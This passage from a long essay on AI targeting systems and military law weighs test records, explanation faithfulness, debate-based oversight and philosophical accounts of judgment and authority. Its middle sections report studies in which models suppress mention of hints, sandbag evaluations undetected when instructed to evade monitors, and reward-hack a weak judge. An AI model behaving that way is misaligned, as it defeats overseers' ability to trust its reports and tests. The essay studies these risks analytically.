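At ten minutes a case, two advisers could answer 3,000 cases in about six weeks, and an army at peace has time for that. The 12 strikes that the advisers reviewed that morning are much weaker evidence. Even if the commander had picked them at random and the system had been right about all 12, its error rate could still be as high as 22 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or about 50 bad proposals among the other 228. With one error in the 12, such as the missing mechanics, that upper limit rises to 34 percent.

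A bad system can pass even the full test. If a system's error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. A manufacturer who tests twenty versions of such a system and presents the one that passed has given little evidence that it is reliable.

The rule also assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases in which the army will use the system, which is hard to arrange in war. An enemy who loses launchers in three workshops will hide the next one elsewhere, whereas a disease does not change in response to a published trial. The fighting may move from trenches into a town. The sample must also include enough cases of each type of target. If 60 of the 3,000 cases were workshops, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for workshops is below about 5 percent.

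The system also has to stay the same. After a software update, the old record describes a program that the army no longer uses. The agents that Davidovic describes would change even without an update, because they adjust to what they remember, so an agent would be slightly different by the end of its testing.

An army could deal with part of this by reviewing a random sample of proposals throughout the war. At 12 reviews an hour for eight hours a day, the two advisers would complete 672 in a week, and if they found no errors, the error rate would probably be below about 0.45 percent. But they would have no time for anything else, and the enemy may change its methods within days. Still, where later evidence can settle the facts, a continuous audit is probably the best basis for trust a commander could have.

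It does not work for proportionality, which has no agreed answers, and the testers could not settle them by taking a vote. Suppose 60 out of 100 reasonable commanders would approve the workshop strike and 40 would refuse. If the majority's answer counts as correct, a system that refuses has made an error, even though 40 reasonable commanders gave the same answer. Testing 3,000 such cases would show quite precisely how often the system agrees with the majority, but not how often it is right.

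The testers could also grade the system only on clear cases, such as a strike expected to kill eighty people in a full school for little military advantage. A system that refused all 3,000 such strikes in a test would be unlikely to approve an outrageous strike of the same type. But to rely on that record, the commander would have to know which of her 240 proposals are clear. If the system sorts them for her, the testers would also need a record of how well it sorts, and lawyers would have to agree on which cases are clear, which may be easier than agreeing on how to decide every case.

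### Whether a system's explanation can be believed

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. If the chain of thought were faithful, the commander could check it for bad reasons and would not need such a long record.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models explain their answers faithfully by slipping hints into questions. If a hint influenced the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, and counted only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent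 of those cases, and how developers had trained a model affected this rate more than its size did.

These percentages are rough, because Young reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. But the type of hint clearly mattered. Models acknowledged a hint only 53.9 percent of the time when it invited them to agree with somebody. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

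Which text the officer reads also matters, and an officer with 240 proposals will read the final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working notes but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A more modest reading is that final answers are short and leave most things out.

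There is more favourable evidence. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models, though *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says they are still far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A hint can make reasoning unnecessary, so the hint tests may make models look less faithful than they would on a long targeting file full of conflicting reports. However, the same paper cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model might settle on a strike early because the file resembles others, then write a page of careful reasoning that had no effect on the decision.

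*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model evaluated. An army needs explanations that help people make similar predictions. If the system explains that it left out the mechanics because they repair enemy vehicles, an adviser can predict that it will also leave out mechanics at other workshops, and can test that prediction at one of them.

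Whether an unfaithful explanation matters in law depends on how the officer uses it. Suppose the workshop's file contains a remark that a general wants the place destroyed, and the remark tips the system towards recommending the strike, but its explanation mentions only the launchers. If an adviser confirms that the launchers are there and the commander decides that the expected harm is not excessive, the general's remark does not make the strike unlawful, because the adviser and commander have judged the stated reasons on their merits. They could do the same with a human analyst who had a private motive.

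But the commander wants the explanations to help her trust the proposals that nobody reviews. The hidden cause matters a great deal there, because the system might recommend the next building on the general's word alone. Reading an explanation carefully also takes time and is a kind of review. At best, explanations from a sample of cases can help testers learn how the system behaves, which adds to a track record but does not replace it.

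### Conduct in tests and conduct in war

A track record from tests is useful only if the system behaves the same way in war. Arkin's governor would behave the same way if given the same inputs. A language model responds to everything in its input, and an exercise differs from a war in many details, so the model could behave differently in the two settings even if nobody intended it to.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, gives a mixed picture of how much developers can learn from tests. Astra is a general-purpose model, not a targeting system, but an army would want to know the same things about an agent that searches for launchers, including whether it stays within its authorised scope, meaning it does only what its users have permitted. An agent that redirected another unit's drone to get a better view of the workshop would have exceeded its scope,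 even if it found the launchers.

According to OpenAI, Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its scope and respecting security boundaries. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor and was less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The company stresses that its concerns about evasion rest largely on tests with such instructions.

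Some of the improvement in flags might reflect weaker detection, since monitors may flag a model less if they find it harder to follow. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favour Astra, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. These results do not establish that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. But if a model can hide some of its abilities from its testers when told to, a good test result cannot rule out that it will behave differently in the field. In that case, 3,000 clean trials would put an upper limit on the error rate in tests but provide little evidence about the error rate in war.

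An army could narrow the gap by running the system alongside real operations for several months without acting on its proposals. Reviewers would then compare the proposals with what people decided and with what they later learned about the targets. This test would be much better than an exercise with invented files. But the enemy would start adapting to the system only after the army began bombing the targets it proposed.

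### Letting AI systems check each other

An officer who reads one model's recommendation, and perhaps asks it questions, is doing what researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who oversee a model in practice are often in this position. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), consultancy may also induce automation bias. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed an alternative called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, picks one. Debate is meant to help a judge who could not find the answer alone recognise a false claim once an opponent has attacked it.

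Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judge could not, though a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from it. Each debate had three rounds. In the consultancy version, a single model argued for one of the two answers, which was wrong half the time. The judges chose the right answer this often:

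| | Unaided | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the true answer more than it helped the opponent. When a single adviser had no opponent, being more persuasive made the judge less accurate. Similarly, if an army has one model both rank the targets and draft the legal justifications, the model's mistakes may become harder to spot as its drafting improves, unless a person or another model argues against it.

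The judges in that experiment had not seen the story, so some of the benefit may have come from learning what was in it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a judge who answered alone. Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same material. The commander is between these two cases, since she can open every file but has no time to read them.

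*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate helped in three of five model pairings, where it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. With only five pairings, the idea that these differences determine whether debate helps is a promising hypothesis more than an established rule.

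A single critique brought most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added almost nothing. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a full debate transcript could run to 900 words, which takes about four minutes to read. At the river, each adviser would need eight hours to read 120 transcripts of that length, but only about 80 minutes to read 120 objections of 150 words each. Checking the objections would take longer, but the adviser can use an objection to decide where to look. If the critic writes that three civilian mechanics are missing from the workshop's estimate, the adviser can go straight to the footage of the people working there.

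People may be better judges of debates than weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They led about half the participants in each experiment to start with a false general belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not change significantly with a single adviser (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Results for the AI judges were mixed. When they began without an implanted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall could be due to chance.

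People improved but were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten. A vote among several people who had read the debate was somewhat more accurate, at 62.5 percent, and giving more weight to confident voters raised this to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help. A commander with several reviewers might therefore do better to collect their answers separately than to have them discuss the case together.

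A judge may also become less reliable when a system learns from its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answers. The model learned to satisfy the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic raised objections to the answers. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. The critic's objections had to be kept short for this to help, because otherwise the critic won almost every time. An army that rewarded its system for proposals that reviewers approved could run into the same problem, and would have no set of correct answers to check the proposals against.

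In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. For one pair of models, this did 6.3 percent better than debate with the weakest judge but slightly worse than debate with stronger judges.

The experiments on debate used only questions with agreed answers, so their accuracy figures cannot be applied to proportionality. In the workshop case, two debaters could bring out the missing mechanics, the weak evidence for the second launcher and the option of using the light bomb. But they could do little more than present the two reasonable commanders' arguments about whether seven deaths would be excessive. If the commander then makes the decision, the debate has helped her judge the strike, and she no longer has to trust a decision that nobody evaluated. She would still need a reason to trust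 a model that made the decision for her.

Davidovic thinks that any overseer able to keep up with LLM agents would also have to be an AI system, and would have to interpret the evidence itself. People might then supervise the overseer, but they would be judging whether it was working as expected, not whether a strike is lawful. She leaves open whether that would be enough. It might be for factual questions, if the overseer tends to make different mistakes from the agent.

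Copies of the same model are unlikely to provide that independence. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5 percent) than a wrong one (8.6 percent). When the panel was made up of different models, they gave up a right answer less often (11.1 percent) than a wrong one (27.8 percent). But even different models may share an assumption. If the agent, the critic and the judge all treat anyone who repairs a launcher as a fighter, none of them will flag that the estimate of 4.0 deaths leaves out the mechanics.

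## Deciding whether a machine's output is a judgment

Suppose engineers improve the system at the commander's headquarters until its outputs are as lawful as a good commander's in every case that people can grade. It now classifies the mechanics as civilians. It recommends against using the heavy bomb on the workshop, and its written explanation is that seven deaths are too many for a strike that would only thin a barrage, since four other launchers can still fire. The commander who refused the strike gave much the same reasons, and he made a judgment. The system may have made one too, or it may only have produced the sentences people usually use to express one.

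Lawyers who write about AI in ordinary courts mostly reserve the word "judgment" for people. Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, use "simulated judgments" for a practice in which a language model helps write opinions while a human judge keeps control of the decision and responsibility for it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), a US appeals court quoted a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Paar (2026), in *404 Justice Not Found*, grants that AI can summarize evidence and state the law like a judge, but argues that judging involves more than that.

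Some legal questions don't depend on the answer. A rule that requires *human* judgment excludes the system's output even if the output is a genuine judgment. Whether or not it is one, the commander may use the output as evidence that the launchers are in the workshop, just as she may use a photograph. Proportionality is the difficult case. If Article 57 requires the deaths to be weighed against the advantage, but not necessarily by a person, then the system can meet the requirement only if it really weighs them.

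### What judgment is

Immanuel Kant thought of judgment as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that further rules cannot supply this ability, because a person would need judgment to apply those rules too. A judge may know every statute and still not see which one fits a case. Kant considered judgment a talent that people can sharpen with examples but cannot learn from instruction. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he distinguished determining judgment, in which a person already has the rule and places the case under it, from reflecting judgment, in which she has only the case and must find a rule for it.

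Deciding that a tank is a military objective is determining judgment. The workshop is harder to classify. The commander has a rule that the harm must not be excessive, but the rule does not settle whether seven deaths are excessive. She needs a more specific principle, perhaps that a modest reduction in the danger to soldiers cannot justify deaths that are almost certain, and she may not have held it before she read the file. This resembles reflecting judgment, though Kant was mainly concerned with beauty and the order of nature.

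H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), traced the difficulty to language and to the limits of foresight. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but people may disagree about roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of rules. Whoever wrote the ban did not think of toy cars and so never decided how much quiet to give up for the children's enjoyment, which leaves the choice to the official applying the ban. In the law of war, a workshop that the launchers left an hour ago raises the same problem. The word "excessive" leaves even more open, because the drafters deliberately chose a general standard. For Hart, the two commanders who disagree about the workshop would both be using discretion that the law gives them.

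Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have such a free choice. In "Hard Cases" (1975) and *Law's Empire* (1986), he described an imaginary judge, Hercules, who has superhuman learning and patience. Hercules works out which political principles best fit the existing statutes and precedents and best justify them morally, then decides the case by those principles. Dworkin thought that this procedure nearly always yields a right answer, even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. If he was right, one of the two commanders could be mistaken about the seven deaths, unless the best interpretation of the law leaves commanders some latitude.

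Hercules, Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, must find principles that fit existing law and be convinced that they are morally sound. A computer that has processed every treaty, manual and war crimes judgment resembles him in learning and patience. But if it reproduces what lawyers have usually written, its output shows at most which principles fit the law.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, made that kind of conviction central to his account of judgment. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished judgment from reckoning. Reckoning is calculation and pattern recognition, at which machines may far surpass people. Judgment is deliberation by someone who has ethical commitments and takes responsibility for acting on them. Whoever judges must also care about the difference between the world and a representation of it. The database listed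 the school at Minab as a military facility, and that error would not matter to a system that only reckons. Smith thought that nobody had built a machine that judges, but he did not claim that it was impossible.

MacIntosh (2016), drawing on Kant, similarly argues that robots could take part in certain elements of law and morality only if they could set ends for themselves and care emotionally about reaching them.

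On Smith's account, people also often fail to judge. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male is reckoning rather than judging, and is doing it poorly. Even so, Smith's account is the least favorable to the system, because it describes what anyone who performs the task must be like, and a perfect record would not be enough to show that a machine meets that standard. Hart and Kant mostly describe a task that rules leave unfinished, which a machine might be able to finish.

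### The argument that nobody can codify moral judgment

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons in 2015. They wanted objections that better technology could not remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) sets out the one about codes:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
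2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

They reach a conclusion about war by adding that just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight, requires fighters to be moral agents, or at least to be under a moral agent's control.

Purves and his co-authors focus mostly on premise 2. They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Arkin's governor illustrates the problem. A programmer who corrected its overbroad rule about cultural landmarks would eventually meet another case that the correction did not fit.

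They treat premise 1 as a fairly obvious fact about computers, which run on step-by-step instructions. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions*, likewise argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. But Philosophical Disquisitions objected in 2015 that machine learning lets a computer infer its own principles from many examples. Language models have since made this objection much stronger. Nobody gives such a model a list of moral principles that covers every case. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and developers then reward it for better answers. If the model can tell an excessive attack from an acceptable one, it learned to do so largely from examples. This is closer to how Kant thought people sharpen their judgment than to how Arkin's team wrote its constraints.

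A defender of the argument could reply that a trained model is still a program. Its billions of numbers and the instructions for using them determine what it does, so together they are a code, even if nobody can read that code.

This reply changes the meaning of "codifiable" between premises. The argument works only if the word has the same meaning in both, and no single meaning makes both premises convincing. If "codifiable" means that someone could state the principles for a person to follow, premise 2 is plausible, but learned models make premise 1 false. If it means only that some finite program could produce the right answers, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 needs a much better defense. McDowell's observation about subtle moral codes concerns rules that people write and apply, so it gives no reason to think that a program with billions of learned numbers, or a brain, must fail in the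 same way.

The argument fails, but that does not show that learned models judge well. When Li and colleagues asked language models whether attack plans were lawful, the models agreed with human experts more often when given a checklist, which codified part of the judgment for them.

Purves and his co-authors also have a fallback position, which does not commit them to an account of what moral judgment requires instead of a code. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to go back and forth between general principles and particular cases, adjusting each until they agree. They believe that no computer could have any of these. A language model can write paragraphs that go back and forth in this way, but whether it holds any convictions to adjust is a question about minds. The argument that moral judgment cannot be reduced to a code does not answer that question.

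Another objection is that the conclusion, even if true, matters little. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgment who attacks the wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misreads the battlefield. A machine without moral judgment does so 5 percent of the time. At these invented rates, soldiers would make 200 wrongful attacks in every 1,000, and machines would make 50. Anyone who prefers the soldiers has to explain why their capacity for judgment justifies 150 more wrongful attacks.

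### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede part of this objection. Their other argument is meant to hold even if the machine's decisions are as good as a person's:

1. It is wrong to leave decisions about killing in war to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these probably require consciousness.
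3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Therefore they cannot act for any reason, and so cannot act for the right ones.
5. Therefore it is wrong to leave decisions about killing in war to them.

The conclusion is not absolute, since it allows that a large enough advantage, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh the wrong.

The support for premise 1 comes from the just war tradition, in which Augustine and others cared about a soldier's intentions as well as his conduct, and from an example. A racist joins a defending country's army because most of the invaders belong to an ethnic group he hates. He kills only enemy soldiers and obeys every rule, but he acts out of hatred. Many people would think it wrong to send him if a better-motivated soldier were available, even though the two would kill the same people. If they are right, a soldier's reasons matter as well as the results.

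This argument has to be moral, because an attacker's hatred of the enemy does not affect whether an attack satisfies the legal rules on distinction and proportionality. A commander who approves the workshop strike because she hates the people of that town has acted lawfully if the strike passes the Galić test.

As a moral argument, it has met several objections. *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) argues that it mistakes what makes a person good for what makes an act good. The racist soldier is a bad man, but it does not follow that he acts badly when he shoots an enemy who is about to shoot his comrades. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

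The objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons has a further weakness. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom had earlier made the objection, acknowledges that it "cuts both ways", because such a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the concern about reasons would favor replacing them. The philosopher Garry Young goes further in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022). He thinks it morally better to use weapons that cannot act for a wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable on the basis of their reasons, and even then the weapons might save more lives.

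The comparison between the racist and the machine also has a weakness. The racist is disturbing partly because of what he would do in other circumstances. He spares civilians today, perhaps because an officer is watching, but his hatred is good reason to expect a massacre when nobody is. A machine with no motives doesn't give us that reason, because it has no hatred to act on.

One version of the worry does apply to the machine, however. Suppose the commander refuses to bomb a school because children would die. She would also refuse if the building had no sign, or if a database listed it as a barracks but she could see a playground. A system might refuse only because the word "school" appears in the file. The two would give identical answers in every test that used the word. So reasons matter in practice even to someone who cares only about results, because a decision made for the right reason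 is more likely to be right in a case nobody tested.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what it leads to, regardless of what the thing that has it is made of. To decide whether the system has judged the strike on the workshop, a functionalist would change the file and see how the output changes. The system's objection to the heavy bomb should weaken considerably if the house next door is empty, and strengthen if there is a school there instead. A note that a general wants the place destroyed should make no difference. If the adviser argues that the enemy will finish the repairs by midnight, the system should reconsider. If it passes these and many similar tests, the functionalist concludes that it has judged the strike, because on this view judging involves nothing more.

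The output must also affect what happens. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the place where thought becomes practical. Arkin's governor was practical in this sense, since its veto stopped the robot from firing, but it involved very little thought.

Behavior alone may not reveal what role an internal state plays. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Its replies might be excellent, but few people would say that it thinks. Most functionalists therefore also care about how the output is produced. This matters in practice for language models, because a model might settle on an answer and then write reasons that had no influence on it. In that case, the sentence about the four other launchers played no part in the recommendation. To check, a functionalist would need to interfere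 with the reasoning and see whether the recommendation changed. The earlier system's score of 71 would fail immediately, because nobody can connect it with any reason.

Another difficulty is that a prediction can look exactly like a judgment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even if an AI system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. Likewise, a junior officer who has worked for a colonel for years may know what the colonel will decide without having any opinion about the strike. The difference between predicting and judging shows in close cases. If 60 of 100 reasonable commanders would approve the workshop strike, "60 percent" is a perfect prediction, but it is not an answer to whether seven deaths are excessive. A functionalist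 can accept this and reply that whether a system predicts or judges depends on the part its output plays, so one has to examine the system to find out.

Skerker and colleagues reject the functionalist view itself. They are willing to grant that a future weapon would behave just as a morally responsible agent would, and they still deny that it could understand moral rules *as* moral rules, in the way that any normal adult distinguishes them from the rules of a game. Understanding the value of someone's life, they argue, starts from the value of one's own. A person knows that she will die, has projects that she chose and suffers when they fail, and can recognize that the same is true of the people in the house next to the workshop. In their view a machine that cannot fear death or enjoy life is even worse placed than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. A person and a machine that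 accepted the same number of civilian deaths and launched the same attack would not be performing the same action. (They use this to argue that an officer who deploys such a machine wrongs the enemy soldiers it kills, which concerns the machine's authority more than its understanding.)

This account describes something that good commanders have, but its argument about machines depends heavily on what its authors can imagine. They find it incredible that a machine could value its own existence. They are also skeptical that a machine could feel anything, and nobody has a test for that. A functionalist could add that caring changes what people do. A commander who cares about the neighbors looks at the footage once more and remembers the strike years later. A machine that did none of this would not be functionally equivalent to her.

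But functionalists should accept another point from Skerker and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of mistake, as Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had done earlier. An attacker makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a moral mistake if he has the facts right but weighs them wrongly, and a practical mistake if he decides correctly but reacts too late. A machine could obey the laws of war as well as people do by making fewer empirical and practical mistakes, even if its moral judgment were poor or absent. So even if the improved system is as lawful as a good commander, its record might be due to better perception. Testing its judgment would require giving people and machines the same facts and comparing their decisions.

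### A language model as an appeal judge

Posner and Saran (2025) report an experiment of this kind for courts in *Judge AI*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. It was based on a real case from the ICTY, the tribunal that tried Galić (Posner and Saran, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The case came in four versions, which varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent should affect the outcome of an appeal.

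GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved similarly, but professional judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant and not by precedent. Posner and Saran then changed the model's instructions to try to make it decide more like the judges, but failed. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applies the law as written and disregards everything else.

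The evidence for the model's result is stronger than the evidence that the judges differed from it. If the 31 judges were divided evenly, about eight decided each version of the case, so two judges deciding differently would have changed that version's result by 25 percentage points. GPT-4o is also only one model, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and 61 federal judges. The judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. According to Lawtee, in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry*, the case concerned a passenger injured in a car accident, and its versions differed in how much sympathy the parties deserved, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. Once one knows the facts, a rule such as a speed limit gives the answer, while a standard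 such as "drive reasonably" leaves something to weigh. GPT-5 was right every time. According to a passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News, the judges were somewhat more likely to follow the law when it was a rule, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they made errors even then.

The versions of the experiment that use a standard are the most relevant to the law of war, because "excessive" is also a standard. But Posner and Saran could call GPT-5 right every time only because they assumed each version had a correct answer. Reasonable commanders don't agree on one in the workshop case. The experiment suggests that a model can apply a standard consistently where lawyers can say what it requires, which is useful for clear cases but much less so for the workshop.

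Posner does not conclude that the model is the better judge. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. Experienced judges may depart from a rule because they see that it would produce an unjust result. A newspaper column excerpted in the law school's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the finding shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing.

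Whether sympathy leads to a wise decision or a mistake probably depends on the type of case. In a criminal appeal, mercy towards a sympathetic defendant may be wise. In the workshop case, a commander who gave more weight to the lives of three likeable mechanics than to those of three surly ones would be making a mistake that a formalist would avoid. The experiment does not suggest that a formalist model would disregard the mechanics' deaths, which, unlike a defendant's charm, are legally relevant under the law of war.

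The two experiments are quite strong evidence about legal reasoning. Every participant received the same facts on paper, so the models did not do well because of better eyesight or faster reactions. Their decisions depended only on the legally relevant facts, which is a good part of what a functionalist would look for.

These results cannot show that either model understood the law. GPT-4o might have grasped why courts follow precedent, or it might have learned only that opinions which describe an earlier case in a certain way usually end by agreeing with it. Its training data may even have included the tribunal's real judgment. Researchers could test some of these possibilities, for instance by giving the model a precedent that sounds applicable but rests on a reason that does not hold in the new case. Enough tests of this kind would eventually settle the question if functionalism is correct,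 but not if Smith or Skerker and colleagues are correct, because then no set of answers could establish that anything matters to the model.

Posner also doubts machine judgment because a model learns from published opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of the law, and the reasons it writes may not be what produced its decision. This is true, but his own experiment suggests that it is also true of people. A judge who let sympathy decide an appeal would be unlikely to say so in the opinion. If a decision were a judgment only when its stated reasons were the real ones, many human decisions would not be judgments.

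He still prefers that a person decide the closest cases. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that if a decision could go either way, a human and not a language model should "flip the coin", so that people can argue about the result. The workshop strike may be that close. But nobody considers flipping a coin to be judgment, so the reason for preferring a human in such a case must be something other than the quality of human judgment.

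## Deciding whether a machine's judgment could have authority

The improved system recommends against dropping the heavy bomb on the workshop. The commander has read the same file and wants to drop the bomb. Even if the recommendation is a genuine and good judgment, she may not have to follow it. She can ignore a retired general who watches the war on television, even if he also judges the workshop well.

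The system would have authority over her if its decision gave her a reason to comply even when she disagreed. If it approves the 228 strikes that nobody has reviewed, she may also want that approval to justify her in ordering them. Either way, someone has to explain why its output should count for more than the general's opinion.

### The case for replacing the commander

The usual explanation of why a machine's judgment could have authority is that the machine would break the law less often than people do, so more civilians would die without it. Arkin hoped for such a machine when he designed his ethical governor. In "Moral Predators" (2010), Bradley Strawser defended the related principle that an army must not expose its soldiers to lethal risks that do nothing for the mission. He concluded that an army has a duty to use drones where they work as well as manned aircraft. He meant drones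 that people fly by remote control, and he later co-wrote arguments against autonomous weapons. But his reasoning extends easily to civilians. If two ways of choosing targets serve the mission equally well, an army that picks the one that kills more civilians must justify that choice to them.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman applied this thought to autonomous weapons in "Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2013). They warned that a ban could prevent armies from developing automation that makes force more precise and spares people nearby. *Double Elevation* (Kalpouzos, 2020) reports that the lawyer Marco Sassòli went further, suggesting that commanders may be obliged to use autonomous weapons if they prove better at taking precautions.

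The argument runs as follows:

1. An army should choose its targets by whichever feasible method leads to the fewest unlawful attacks on civilians.
2. The machine would make fewer unlawful attacks than officers would.
3. Nothing gained by keeping officers in charge is worth the additional deaths.
4. Therefore the machine should decide.

Suppose that in a campaign of 500 strikes, officers would approve 30 unlawful ones and the machine would approve 10, and that each unlawful strike would kill four civilians. Then 80 more civilians would die if the army kept the officers, which is a lot of deaths to accept for a principle.

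However, fewer violations do not guarantee fewer deaths. If the machine's 10 mistakes killed 20 people each, they would kill 200, compared with 120 for the officers. The argument also leaves out the option of using both. If every strike needed approval from both an officer and the machine, the army would make no more unlawful strikes than it would with either alone, as long as the officers stayed as careful as before. The case for replacement is therefore strongest where a strike cannot wait for an officer to review it. That may be true of the launcher at dawn, but most of the 228 proposals can wait until evening.

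### Raz's account of authority

A better record would not by itself give a machine authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what else authority requires. He thought that authorities exist to serve the people under them by helping them act on reasons they already have. If two neighbors take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator, she should decide it on the reasons that already apply to them, and they should then follow her decision instead of resuming the quarrel.

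Under Raz's *normal justification thesis*, one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The reasons that apply to the commander include the law of war, the lives of the people beside the workshop and the safety of her soldiers. If she would attack fewer civilians by following the system than by deciding for herself, the thesis supports the system's authority.

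On this view, authority can cover some matters and not others. Raz observed that a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, while it has authority over most other people. Similarly, the system might have authority over the commander about tanks in open country but not about the 38 individuals.

A machine's judgment should be compared with the human legal review that an army could feasibly provide. Otherwise an army could create authority for mediocre software by dismissing its legal advisers.

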